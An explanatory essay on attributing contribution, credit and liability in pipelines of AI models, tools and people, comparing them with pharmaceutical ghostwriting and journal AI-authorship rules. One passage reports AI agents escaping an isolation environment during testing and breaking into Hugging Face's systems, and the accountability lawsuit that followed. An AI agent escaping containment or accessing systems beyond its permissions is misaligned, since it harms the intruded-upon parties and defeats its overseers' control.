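# Attributing contribution and responsibility in pipelines of AI models, tools and people

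## What is being attributed when models, tools and people make something together?

Attribution means tracing an outcome back to whatever produced it, and to whoever deserves the praise or must answer for the damage. This is usually easy for a letter or a chair. It is harder for something made by a *pipeline*, which is a chain or network of AI models, software tools and people that together produce one output, such as a research report, a piece of code or a medical summary. Many pipelines now contain *agents*, AI models that act in steps, calling tools or passing messages to other agents. Different organisations often own different parts of a pipeline. A *party* to the pipeline is any person or organisation that builds, supplies, runs or signs for a part.

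### Why the output has no obvious maker

An agent plans how to do a task, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats the cycle. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes what changes when two agents are linked. The link can be a structured call from one program to another, a message in plain English, or a folder that both agents read from and write to. Each agent's behaviour can then depend on the other's, and the whole system behaves in ways that no one could fully predict from any single agent's design. So an engineer can know what every part is for and still not know which part to credit for a given paragraph.

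Reid and colleagues consulted representatives of online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and as of mid-2026 they had not seen any organisation deliberately connect agents across business functions. They did find agents working together on a smaller scale, in coding tools where one agent divides a job among several others, and in some customer-facing systems where a router passes each query to a specialist agent. But specialist suppliers now sell agents as a service, so an organisation can buy one without the expertise to build it. Even one such purchase is enough to involve more than one company in producing an answer.

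Every model also has its own supply chain. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives a medical example. A healthcare provider hires a contractor to deliver a diagnostic system. The contractor gets access to a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt) from its developer and trains it further on medical data that a specialist data firm has helped to prepare. A software company writes the program around it. Five organisations are therefore involved before a clinician uses the system. The healthcare provider can stop using the system at any time but may have had little say in its design, while the data firm may have shaped the output a great deal without ever meeting a patient.

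*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, concludes that no single point in such a stack holds responsibility. It adds that the person on the receiving end deals with the software first and reaches a human only afterwards. The software's prompt, fluent answers make it harder to see which human ought to be answering. Ethicists call the general difficulty the problem of many hands, and it is much older than AI.

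### Six things that can fall on different parties

People who ask "who did this?" may want any of several answers. *Contribution* is what a component or person did that changed the output. *Credit* is recognition given for a contribution. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared in the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins. The system makes the predictions and the two people have the prize. Few would call that unfair, since the prize was for building the system, but anyone who read contributions off a list of laureates would get the wrong idea of what predicts the proteins. (Concealment can part the two as well, as when drug companies paid unnamed writers for articles that academics signed.)

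*Authorship* is the status of a work's named maker, and it normally carries both credit and a promise to stand behind the contents. In the report by Reid and colleagues, for example, the front matter shows contribution, authorship, ownership and the refusal of liability belonging to different parties. AI tools helped to search and summarise the literature and to tighten the wording. Five people are the authors, and they take full responsibility for the text and the process that led to it. Their employer, the Gradient Institute, owns the copyright. The government department that paid for the report accepts no liability for losses that come from relying on it, though a disclaimer only states a party's own position and a court might disagree.

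*Responsibility* can mean being properly open to praise or blame for an outcome, or having the duty to see to it, and the two senses are easily confused. The Law Commission notes numerous examples of lawyers who used AI for legal research and then cited cases that do not exist. The model contributed the invented case, but the lawyer had the duty from the start to make sure the case was real, and is the one open to blame.

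*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) implies that the duty could not have belonged to the model. Adapting a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, it separates causing an outcome from having a role, being liable and being morally responsible. Within a role it distinguishes tasks from duties, and it argues that an AI system can have only tasks because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion on the grounds that AI systems lack consciousness or understanding. The claim also covers legal duties. Even if all of these arguments about moral duty fail, an AI system has no legal duties, because no legal system treats it as a person.

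*Accountability* is the obligation to explain an outcome to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued in November. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the complaint puts the number of agents at about 700 and names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. These organisations have to explain an intrusion that the agents carried out. As part of its explanation, OpenAI says that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that the state has singled out one of them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

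*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm or be penalised for it. In the California case, the state is seeking 2,500 dollars from each defendant for every violation it can prove, among other remedies, but its claims are still allegations. OpenAI is already accountable, but nobody has yet established that it is liable.

Liability can also fall on someone other than the party nearest to the victim. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, where a snail was found in a bottle of ginger beer, the producer was answerable in negligence, not the retailer, as the Law Commission notes. Liability can even fall on a party that did nothing, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's careless driving. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI that builds on the scheme of Porter and colleagues, argues more generally that a party can be vicariously responsible with no causal contribution at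 all. This is in tension with Porter and colleagues' own view that causing an outcome is a necessary condition of liability for it. The employer's case suggests that the two views can be reconciled by requiring that someone caused the harm, but not that the liable party did.

### From outcome to component, and from component to party

Courts can hear claims against people and companies, regulators can sanction them, and employers can dismiss staff, but none of this works on an AI model. The Law Commission explains that nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system because it has no legal personality. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that an AI system cannot go to jail. Reid and colleagues add that dismissal would not deter an AI agent, because its identity is transient. An operator can switch a model off, but the model has no wages to lose, and other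 copies of it may be running elsewhere.

Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its customer-service chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own misstatements. The tribunal called the argument "remarkable" and held the airline responsible.

Attribution in a pipeline therefore takes two steps. One identifies which model, tool or person caused the outcome. The other identifies which person or organisation answers for that component, and in which of the senses above. Reid and colleagues define attribution as assigning causal responsibility to both the agents and their principals (the people or organisations the agents act for), which covers both steps. The steps are worth keeping separate because either can fail while the other succeeds.

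The search for the component can fail even when there is a log. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agent A delegates a task to agent B. Agent B calls on a third-party skill, a packaged ability that another company wrote, and the skill queries an outside service, which returns sensitive data. The log records B's call to the service, but not that A started the task or that B chose the skill while carrying it out. As a result, B's operator may get the blame for a decision that began elsewhere.

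It can be clear which component acted but not which party is responsible. Blycha and colleagues examine the technical protocols through which agents now connect to tools and to one another. These protocols can show that a particular agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not whom it legally acted for, whether that person had the authority to do the thing, or who is liable for any loss. Blycha and colleagues call this the legal attribution gap and propose an official registry of agents to close it. Their claim is partly about speed, since the Air Canada tribunal found the responsible party without a registry, but only after the event. That case also involved a single chatbot with one obvious owner, and finding the responsible party would have taken more work in a pipeline with parts from several companies.

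A more modest device is identity binding, the term *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) uses for verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. The name need not be made public. In the Chinese identity scheme that *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes, a person proves their identity once but must then deliberately link each agent to it, although sub-agents that share a parent's connection to its tools inherit the parent's link. Binding establishes whose agent it was, but not whether the owner did anything wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that the link can be useful even where the owner is not fully responsible for what the agent did.

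This is the law as it stands in late 2026, and some legislators want to change it. A government bill in Argentina, still not enacted in late September, would allow companies run by AI. EFE's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) describes the bill as giving AI legal personality and quotes experts who fear impunity. The bill is less radical than that description suggests, because each company would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*). Tracing responsibility from a component to a party would therefore still lead to a person. In Kentucky, by contrast, a state representative has proposed a law confirming that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would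 ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

### One dosing summary, two runs

In a hypothetical case, a hospital orders a summary of a drug's correct dose from a pipeline of five models and one physician.

| Component | Task | What it does in the bad run |
|---|---|---|
| Planning model | Assigns the work | Assigns the work |
| Search model S1 (one vendor) | Looks for trials | Misreads 5 mg as 50 mg |
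| Search model S2 (another vendor) | Looks for trials | Finds nothing |
| Model D | Drafts the summary | Copies the figure |
| Model C | Checks every figure against its source | Passes the figure |
| Physician R | Signs | Signs |

In the good run, S1 and S2 each find the key trial, and D writes it up. In the bad run, the hospital gets a signed summary that gives ten times the right dose. Any one of S1, C or R would have stopped the error by acting correctly.

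R is the only entry in the table that is both a component and a party. Nobody has to trace R back to a separate party, so R is the easiest to reach when something goes wrong. *LAAF* lists "ceremonial sign-off" among the ways in which human oversight fails, and a signature alone does not show whether R's sign-off was ceremonial.

Suppose the hospital wants to give credit for the good run. Both search models found the same trial, so the summary would presumably have been the same if only one had found it. Should each vendor's model get full credit, half or none? D wrote the sentences, but is drafting the main contribution when the finding came from elsewhere? If C checked every figure and had nothing to correct, did it contribute anything? Should the planning model get some credit for assigning the work? And is R the author of the summary, or only the person who vouches for it?

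The bad run raises more uncomfortable questions. S1 introduced the error, C had the task of catching this sort of error, and R had the last chance to catch it. If any one of the three could have prevented it, is each fully to blame, or is each a third to blame? Is D, as a drafter, at fault for faithfully passing on what it received? Is S2 blameless because it got nothing wrong, even though it also found nothing? Which of the parties owes an explanation, and which owes money: the vendor that supplied S1, whoever gave C its instruction and trusted C to follow it, the hospital that ordered the summary, or R? If R ends up answering for the whole pipeline, is that because R was most at fault, or because R is the only component that anyone can punish?

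## What did drug-company ghostwriting show about hidden contributors?

Physician R signed a summary that other parts of the pipeline had researched, drafted and checked. For years drug companies made similar arrangements for journal articles, with one person writing the article and another signing it. The writer is a *ghost author*, someone whose work merits authorship or acknowledgement but who is not named. The signer is a *guest author* if they did not do an author's work. Lawsuits have since forced several companies to hand over internal files, so some of these articles can now be traced from marketing plan to publication.

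### Wyeth, DesignWrite and the hormone articles

More than 14,000 plaintiffs sued the drug company Wyeth over breast cancers that developed while they were taking Prempro, its combined hormone pill for menopause. The journal *PLoS Medicine* and the *New York Times* intervened in the litigation and won the release of about 1,500 documents. *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010) used them to reconstruct how Wyeth's articles came about. Fugh-Berman had been a paid expert witness in the case, which is a reason to read the commentary with some care, but the documents are public and the sequence of drafts is hard to dispute.

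Wyeth hired DesignWrite, a medical education and communication company that planned and wrote scientific articles for clients. DesignWrite sent Wyeth a first draft and worked the company's comments into a second. The academic who was going to sign the paper first saw it at this stage, after Wyeth had approved it. DesignWrite added the academic's comments, if any, to a third draft and helped submit the paper to a journal. If the journal's reviewers objected, DesignWrite's writers drafted replies. In one reply, they argued for keeping a sentence that played down the link between estrogen and breast cancer.

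Karen Mittleman, who supervised DesignWrite's writers, told a prospective co-author, "The beauty of this process is that we become your postdocs!" Unlike a postdoc, who works for the professor, DesignWrite worked for Wyeth. The agency charged $25,000 for each of four clinical trial reports and $20,000, later $25,000, for each review article. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that the academics were paid for signing, though they did get a publication.

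Wyeth paid for particular messages. At a planning meeting in 2000, participants suggested a physician to sign a paper questioning whether progestins, the class of hormone that Prempro combines with estrogen, cause breast cancer. The ghostwriter's instructions were to give reasons why they might not. The article, published in 2003, concluded that research had given no physiological basis for implicating progestin. By then a large randomised trial, the Women's Health Initiative, had found that hormone therapy raised the risk of breast cancer.

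Fugh-Berman also matched planned messages to printed sentences in a 2001 journal supplement on hormones and breast health. Wyeth spent $413,140.60 on the supplement, its accreditation as medical education and the meeting behind it, and copies went to 128,000 physicians. The supplement disclosed a grant from Wyeth and carried a disclaimer that the opinions were the authors' own. It did not mention DesignWrite, which had drafted the articles and planned their messages.

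Some signers took an active part. One coauthor complained of many factual errors in what DesignWrite had sent her, and agreed to be an author only after the agency had made her numerous changes. Another tried unsuccessfully to credit the ghostwriter as a coauthor. In general, though, Wyeth and DesignWrite accepted revisions as long as the marketing message remained. They also treated signers as interchangeable. When a colleague asked about reusing old papers, Gerald Burr of Wyeth advised giving the agency's original draft to new authors to modify: "you can plagiarize the way we did when we wrote papers in college". He reasoned that Wyeth owned the draft, though not the published version.

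Fugh-Berman concludes that such articles almost certainly helped spread hormone use among millions of women who had no medical need for it. That seems likely, given the scale of the mailings, but Wyeth's files don't show what doctors would have prescribed without the articles.

### Vioxx, Paxil and Roundup

In 2008 Joseph Ross and three colleagues described in *JAMA* about 250 documents from litigation over Merck's painkiller Vioxx, in which they had been consultants to the plaintiffs. The work followed much the same order as at Wyeth. Merck's employees, sometimes with an agency, prepared reports of trials and then recruited academics, who were often listed as first or second author. For review articles, marketing staff planned the manuscript, an agency wrote it, and the recruited academic was commonly the only listed author. Of the 24 published trial reports, 22 disclosed Merck's funding,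 but only 36 of the 72 published reviews disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or any payment to the author.

The publisher could also be involved. *A portrait of commissioned literature* (Bernisson, 2026) recounts how a 2009 court case exposed an Elsevier journal, the *Australasian Journal of Bone and Joint Medicine*, whose articles included disguised advertisements for Vioxx. Elsevier's own communications agency had taken part, and Elsevier sold the agency the next year.

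Study 329 is a less clear case of ghostwriting. The trial compared the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) with an older drug and a placebo in 275 depressed adolescents over eight weeks, according to *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* in Psychiatric News. A 2001 article on the trial concluded that Paxil was safe and effective for adolescents. But the researchers did not report the two primary outcomes they had planned, according to Time magazine, and a 2015 reanalysis found the drug ineffective and unsafe for teenagers. In 2012 Paxil's maker, GlaxoSmithKline, had agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included an allegation that it had helped prepare and distribute a misleading article. Critics also allege that a ghostwriter wrote the 2001 article, which its authors deny, and that at least 10 of the 22 authors contributed nothing substantial.

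On 30 September 2025 the journal attached an expression of concern to the article, a notice that warns readers of doubts without withdrawing the work. The notice gave no details of the concerns. Three weeks earlier, a lawyer had sued the journal's owner and Elsevier under consumer-protection law to force a retraction (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). The defendants asked for dismissal partly under a statute that protects public debate from lawsuits (Superior Court of the District of Columbia, *Order*, 2026), and the judge dismissed the case (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*).

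In 2015 William Heydens, a scientist at the chemical company Monsanto, plainly described guest authorship when he proposed a way to save money on a paper about glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. Monsanto's staff would write the paper and outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". Heydens recalled that the company had handled a 2000 review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro in the same way. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes an email from 2000 praising seven Monsanto employees for three years of work, including writing and "relationship building with the papers' authors".

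A court case made the Heydens email public in 2017, but the journal didn't retract the review until November 2025. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that nobody had complained directly to the editor, Martin van den Berg, until two researchers, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, wrote in July 2025. When it was retracted, the review had 614 citations. Van den Berg retracted it mainly because Monsanto employees had apparently co-written it without credit as coauthors, but also because its conclusions on cancer relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replies that the acknowledgements thanked Monsanto's scientists for significant contributions and "scientific support". The acknowledgements did thank them, but the emails describe a larger role than that wording suggests.

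In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, an editorial with 66 authors, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) want the journal to reverse the retraction. They argue that van den Berg identified no scientific flaw, that the studies missing from the review belonged to Monsanto's competitors, and that regulators who saw those studies reached similar conclusions. The authors include current and former employees of Dow Chemical and several consultancies, and Helmut Greim, whose 2015 review they offer as confirmation.

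They are right that hidden authorship does not make a conclusion false. Researchers still disagree about whether glyphosate causes cancer, as PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) notes, and the retraction could not settle that. But the argument is weaker for a review than for a proof, because a review is largely a judgement about which studies to believe. Readers who think an outsider made that judgement will give it more weight than they would if they knew it was the manufacturer's.

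A regulator may know that an article was ghostwritten while the people who rely on it do not. In June 2026 *Mother Jones* published a memo from the US Environmental Protection Agency about a different glyphosate paper, from 2013. According to SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026), the agency had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote the paper, but it never told the public and kept relying on it.

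### Why one count finds 11% and another 75%

Court files are a poor guide to how common ghost authors are, since lawyers look where they already suspect something. Researchers have used surveys instead. Annette Flanagin and colleagues surveyed corresponding authors about who had done the work on their 1996 articles in six medical journals, and Joseph Wislar and colleagues repeated the survey for articles from 2008. *And the credit goes to …*, a 2022 survey of social scientists, provides a comparison from a field with fewer commercial sponsors.

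In *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials*, Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2007) examined 44 company-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994–1995. They compared each trial's protocol, the plan filed before a trial begins, with the published report. They counted someone as a ghost author if that person wrote the protocol, analysed the data or wrote the manuscript but was not named anywhere in the publication, including the acknowledgements.

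| Study | What it covered | Method | Articles with a ghost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flanagin and colleagues | 809 medical articles of all types, 1996 | Survey | 11% |
| Wislar and colleagues | 622 medical articles of all types, 2008 | Survey | 8% |
| *And the credit goes to …* | 1,878 social science papers | Survey | 3% |
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 44 company-initiated drug trials | Protocol against publication | 75% |

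(Gøtzsche and colleagues put the 1996 figure at 13%, apparently because they add the 2% of articles that, as *Transgression in scientific communication* reports, had both ghost and guest authors.)

Part of the gap arises because a survey depends on the corresponding author, who may be a guest author with good reason to keep quiet, or may not know who ran the statistics at the company. About three in ten of those Flanagin and colleagues approached did not reply. The samples also differ, and there is less to hide in editorials and university research than in trials where the company collects the data.

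But much of the gap comes from the definition. Wager (2007), in *Authors, Ghosts, Damned Lies, and Statisticians*, notes that Gøtzsche and colleagues based theirs only loosely on the medical journals' standard criteria, which require an author to have done several kinds of work. In 31 of the 33 trials where they found ghosts, the ghosts were statisticians. So the 75% figure doesn't measure how many trials a firm like DesignWrite had written up.

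Gøtzsche and colleagues defend counting the statisticians, arguing that the analysis has a crucial influence on what goes into the article. They add that it is wrong to deny someone who did that work the chance to comment on the paper and approve it. The standard criteria require that approval, so a statistician who was never shown the draft fails them because of the company's decision. The researchers' definition is better for identifying who changed the output, but their figure is little help in identifying who secretly wrote the prose. They found medical writers acknowledged in only four of the 44 reports.

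The social scientists reported that ghost authors were rare in their papers, but that 43% of the papers had at least one guest author. Unearned credit seems to be far more common than hidden work when there is no sponsor to hide.

### Ghost management or ordinary collaboration?

Sergio Sismondo, who studies the drug industry, argued in 2007 that a focus on ghostwriting misses most of what companies do. In what Sismondo calls *ghost management*, a company and its agents shape the research, analysis, writing and publication. Bernisson relates that Sismondo used a list of publications that emerged from a lawsuit to estimate that agencies had managed between 18 and 40% of the articles on the antidepressant Zoloft. If this is right, naming the writer is not enough, because it doesn't reveal the sponsor's control over everything else.

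Contracts partly support the argument. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* examined 456 trial protocols that mentioned an agreement about publishing the results. In 86% of them, the industry partner had the right to disapprove or review manuscripts. This figure combines the right to veto a manuscript with the right only to read and comment on it, which gives much less control. Most of the resulting articles did not mention the agreement.

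The philosopher Quill Kukla argued in *Author TBD* (2012) that ghostwriting extends practices medicine already accepts. In a large trial, clinicians, statisticians and data managers at many sites divide the work, and none of them understands the whole well enough to vouch for it. Respectable researchers therefore sign for work they did not do and could not fully check, and a company that hires a ghostwriter takes this further. Kukla does not offer this as an excuse for ghostwriting, but as evidence that respectable research has the same problem with accountability.

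McHenry (2010), in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, takes the more traditional view that academic authorship is an assertion of intellectual responsibility. The two views can be reconciled, because McHenry describes what readers take a signature to mean, and Kukla explains why it often cannot mean that in a big collaboration. Kukla's argument does not make Wyeth's conduct ordinary, however, because Wyeth hid contributors and a trial group that lists its statisticians does not, even though the group may be unable to vouch for every number.

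Professional medical writers object to the word "ghost". They argue that many researchers write slowly, badly or in a second language, and that a trained writer deceives nobody by helping them, provided the writer follows the authors' directions and the article names both the writer and the funder. Some evidence suggests that such help improves articles. William Gattrell and colleagues, some of whom worked for a communications agency, found in 2016 that trial reports with acknowledged writing support followed reporting guidelines more completely, although better-funded trials may have had both good writers and good records. The defence seems sound where the authors direct the writer, but DesignWrite's writers took their directions from Wyeth.

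### What the remedies achieved

Most remedies have relied on disclosure. In 2003, guidelines on good publication practice asked drug companies to make clear their part in analysing data and preparing manuscripts. Gøtzsche and colleagues counted only six companies that had endorsed the guidelines by 2007. They also urged journals to list what each author had done, which only one of the 44 trial reports they examined did.

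In the author surveys, the share of articles with ghost authors fell from 11% in 1996 to 8% in 2008, while the share with guest authors barely changed. Both surveys relied on self-reporting, so the drop could mean that conduct had improved or that authors had become more careful about what they admitted.

More recent evidence is mixed. Bernisson collected 29,911 commissioned papers, of which 25,423 acknowledge medical writing, so disclosure is now routine in at least part of the literature. But most of those papers were found by searching for an acknowledgement. Bernisson also looked at 4,784 papers from agencies' own websites and from publication lists released in litigation. Only 18% of these named an agency in the acknowledgements, and 34% had agency staff among the authors, so at least about 48% did neither. This is not a rate of ghostwriting, because some of those papers may have been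 the agencies' own research, with no hired writing. The figures do suggest that searching acknowledgements misses many papers that agencies worked on.

Other proposals went further. In *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?*, Gøtzsche called for institutions to treat ghostwriting as scientific misconduct. Simon Stern and Trudo Lemmens argued in 2011 that guest authors should be liable for fraud, because their signature is a false statement that readers rely on. The subtitle of *Ghostwriting Revisited*, a 2011 *PLoS Medicine* editorial about that summer's proposals, included the words "few solutions in sight". No guest author is publicly known to have paid damages on the fraud theory. Williams's college looked into the glyphosate review and found no evidence of a breach of its policy against signing ghostwritten papers. The large payments have come from companies,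 which had money and had left records.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

If the hospital issued the dosing summary as R's own work, it would conceal where the text came from, much as Wyeth did. If R had barely read the summary, R would be a guest author. Like DesignWrite's academics, R joins after others have chosen the evidence and drafted the text. The co-author who caught DesignWrite's errors knew the subject and was willing to withhold her name. R could have the same knowledge and willingness, but would have to open the original trial report to discover that 50 mg should have been 5 mg.

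A human ghostwriter, however, can testify. Lawyers took sworn depositions from DesignWrite's staff and could ask them who had requested what. Model D can produce an explanation if asked, but it may have no memory of the run, the reasons it gives may be made up, and the threat of a perjury charge can't deter it. Investigators would have to depend on the *trace*, the step-by-step record of the run, which can be more complete than a witness's memory if somebody keeps it. Gøtzsche and colleagues cite a report of writers erasing the file history of manuscripts before submission, and a vendor with something to hide could delete a log just as easily. Even a surviving record is of little use unless someone with the power to act reads it, as the eight years between the court release of Monsanto's emails and the retraction suggest.

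The other difference is that Wyeth knew what conclusions it wanted in the articles, whereas nobody wanted the 50 mg error in the summary. Asking who stood to gain would have led an investigator to Wyeth, but it wouldn't help explain this error. The question could be useful in other pipelines. For example, a drug company might supply S1 and instruct it to favour the company's own trials. "Ghost management" would then be an accurate description, with the instruction to the model in place of the publication plan.

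A pipeline with no such sponsor more closely resembles the large collaborations Kukla describes. S1 searched, D drafted, C checked and R signed, and none of them was in a position to vouch for the whole. Listing all the models beside R's name would end the concealment, but it would not correct the dose.

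## Can a model be an author, and what can be recorded instead?

Publishers bar AI from the byline, so any journal with a published policy on the matter is unlikely to let the hospital list its models as authors beside R. But a model can do much of what authors do, and leaving it off the byline makes the record of contributions incomplete. Editors, researchers and programmers have proposed several other ways to record what a model did.

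### The four criteria, applied to a model

Medical journals mostly take their definition of an author from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. "Substantial contributions to the conception or design of the work", or to "the acquisition, analysis, or interpretation of data"
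2. "Drafting the work or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content"
3. "Final approval of the version to be published"
4. "Agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work", which means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity

Models can meet the first criterion, because it requires only one kind of contribution from the list, and S1 and S2 acquire data whenever they find a trial. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a fuller example, in which researchers used a system of coding agents to automate parts of a project on training neural networks without backpropagation, the usual method. The conference ALIFE 2026 accepted the resulting paper for a main talk. People verified and edited the manuscript before submitting it, so the case is evidence that agents can contribute to publishable research, but not that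 they can produce it alone.

Model D plainly meets the drafting half of the second criterion. It is less clear whether a model can review a text critically. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports on a conference where three models reviewed every paper. One of them flagged a statistic given as 0.0148 in a paper's text and 0.005 in a table. But Gemini 2.5 Pro called another paper "technically flawless" when the human reviewer suspected cherry-picked results. On a six-point scale, Gemini's scores differed from the human experts' by 2.73 points on average, and GPT-5's by 0.91. These were 2025 models, and the better ones were already producing what would pass for critical review.

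ICMJE has also changed this criterion from "revising" the work critically to only reviewing it. This change matters more for people, since R could now meet the criterion without changing the text.

Final approval is easy to imitate. The pipeline's operator could have C return "approved" or "rejected" and set the pipeline to stop if C rejects the text, which would give C a kind of veto. However, a person who approves a text is committed to that version of it, whereas an operator who dislikes C's verdict can rerun C until the verdict changes, which makes the approval really the operator's.

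Models fail the fourth criterion. A model can print a promise to be accountable, and it can even help an investigation by repeating an analysis, but nobody can make it answer for the work, and its vendor may have withdrawn it by the time a question arrives. ICMJE gives this as its reason for banning chatbots from authorship: a chatbot cannot take responsibility for whether the work is accurate, honest and original. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct, also gives a legal reason. AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement (COPE (2023)). Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, gives the moral reason that nobody can hold an agent morally responsible for what it contributes. If a legislature gave AI systems legal personality, COPE's legal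 reason would weaken, but Pennock's moral reason would be unaffected.

Dead authors are an awkward case for all of these arguments. Journals sometimes list a researcher who died before the paper was finished, and who can neither approve the final text nor answer for it. The surviving authors answer for it instead, much as R would answer for the models. One can reasonably defend the listing on the grounds that the dead researcher earned the credit and was answerable while doing the work, but this implies that bylines exist partly to honour people and not only to record who is accountable.

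### The journals' rules in late 2026

ICMJE (2026) still bars AI authors after revising its recommendations in January to add a section on AI. Authors who used AI must describe how they used it, in the cover letter and in the work. They report help with writing in the acknowledgements and help with data or figures in the methods. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, ICMJE asks for the name of the tool and its purpose. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, journals may treat nondisclosure as misconduct in some circumstances, and authors may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source.

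COPE's February 2023 position statement makes authors fully responsible for every part of a manuscript, including the parts an AI tool produced. COPE has since tightened its retraction guidelines. According to Knowledgespeak's *COPE issues revised retraction guidelines addressing paper mills and third-party involvement*, journals should now retract an article if they cannot verify who wrote it or if it is unclear who is accountable for it. The guidelines also list misrepresentation, including undisclosed use of AI, as a ground for retraction.

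Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, sorts uses of AI by risk in *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026). Green uses, such as polishing the language, add no new intellectual content. Amber uses may influence interpretation, and authors must verify and disclose them. Red uses are forbidden, including naming an AI system as an author and presenting a model's conclusions as a person's. D's work would be amber, since drafting an explanatory summary is one of the examples. The pipeline as a whole is harder to place, because Springer Nature also holds that AI "must not determine conclusions", and the dose is the summary's only real conclusion. In *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers*, the publisher adds that AI should not write entire manuscripts and that authors should end each paper with an AI Use Declaration accepting full accountability.

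*Science* began with a stricter rule. In January 2023 its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, wrote that authors could not use text from ChatGPT or any other AI tool. The journal and its sister titles dropped that ban in November 2023 but kept the ban on AI authors, as Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* reported. Under their current rules, according to Manusights' *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, authors must declare AI drafting in the acknowledgements and AI data analysis in the methods, giving the model's name and version each time. They need not declare using AI for language polishing or literature searches.

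Under those rules, someone writing a dosing article would have to declare D but might never mention S1, although the bad run went wrong there. An editor could reply that reading a dose out of a trial report is data analysis, which authors must declare. But an author who thought of S1 as a search tool could leave it out in good faith.

Chinese journals have reached the same position on authorship. Zhang (2026), in *当学术期刊集体给AI“立规矩”*, a commentary for China Youth Daily, describes how at least five of them published AI rules within about two weeks in August 2026. One, the social science journal of Beijing Technology and Business University, accepts only natural persons with legal capacity as signatories. Zhang argues that the right to sign a paper is essentially about responsibility, not honour or rank.

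Purdy's *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements* likewise found that every policy it studied rejected AI authors, and Manusights found no exceptions among 49 policies. The rules on disclosure are less settled, and *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) appeared as recently as 2 December. These policies don't apply outside journals, where AI laboratories have begun to release mathematical proofs under a model's name.

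### Papers with no author

Well before chatbots, the philosopher Barton Moffatt argued that the ICMJE criteria can leave a paper with no author. Moffatt called these *orphan papers*. They can arise because an author has to meet every criterion. Suppose one person designs a study and collects the data, and another writes it up. Neither qualifies as an author, because the first has not drafted or reviewed the text and the second has not contributed to the research.

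Moffatt also thought that the criteria allowed the ghostwriting they were meant to prevent. A hired writer who only drafts the text does not qualify as an author, so a company can leave the writer off the byline and still comply. Alastair Matheson similarly argued in *How Industry Uses the ICMJE Guidelines to Manipulate Authorship* (2011) that companies could exaggerate the academics' contributions and list the commercial writers as contributors "in the small print". Moffatt preferred an older rule from the World Association of Medical Editors, under which a substantial intellectual contribution was enough for authorship.

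ICMJE partly solves the problem of orphan papers, which have no one who qualifies as an author. Anyone who meets the first criterion should now get the opportunity to review, draft and approve the manuscript, so a paper is no longer an orphan if the person who designed the study gets to see the draft. *On plurality and authorship in science* (2018), a letter replying to a later paper by Moffatt, argues that the revised criteria capture the essentials of authorship, namely intellectual contribution and accountability.

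But this answer doesn't work for a paper written mostly by machine. Suppose someone gives a team of agents a one-line question. The agents design a study, run it and write it up. The person reads the result critically, approves it and agrees to answer for it. The agents meet the first two criteria and fail the fourth. The person meets the last three, but it is doubtful that a one-line question counts as a substantial contribution to the study's conception. Letting the agents approve the text would not help, because they still could not answer for it. So by the letter of the rules, this paper has no author. The dosing summary would have no author either if R only read and signed it.

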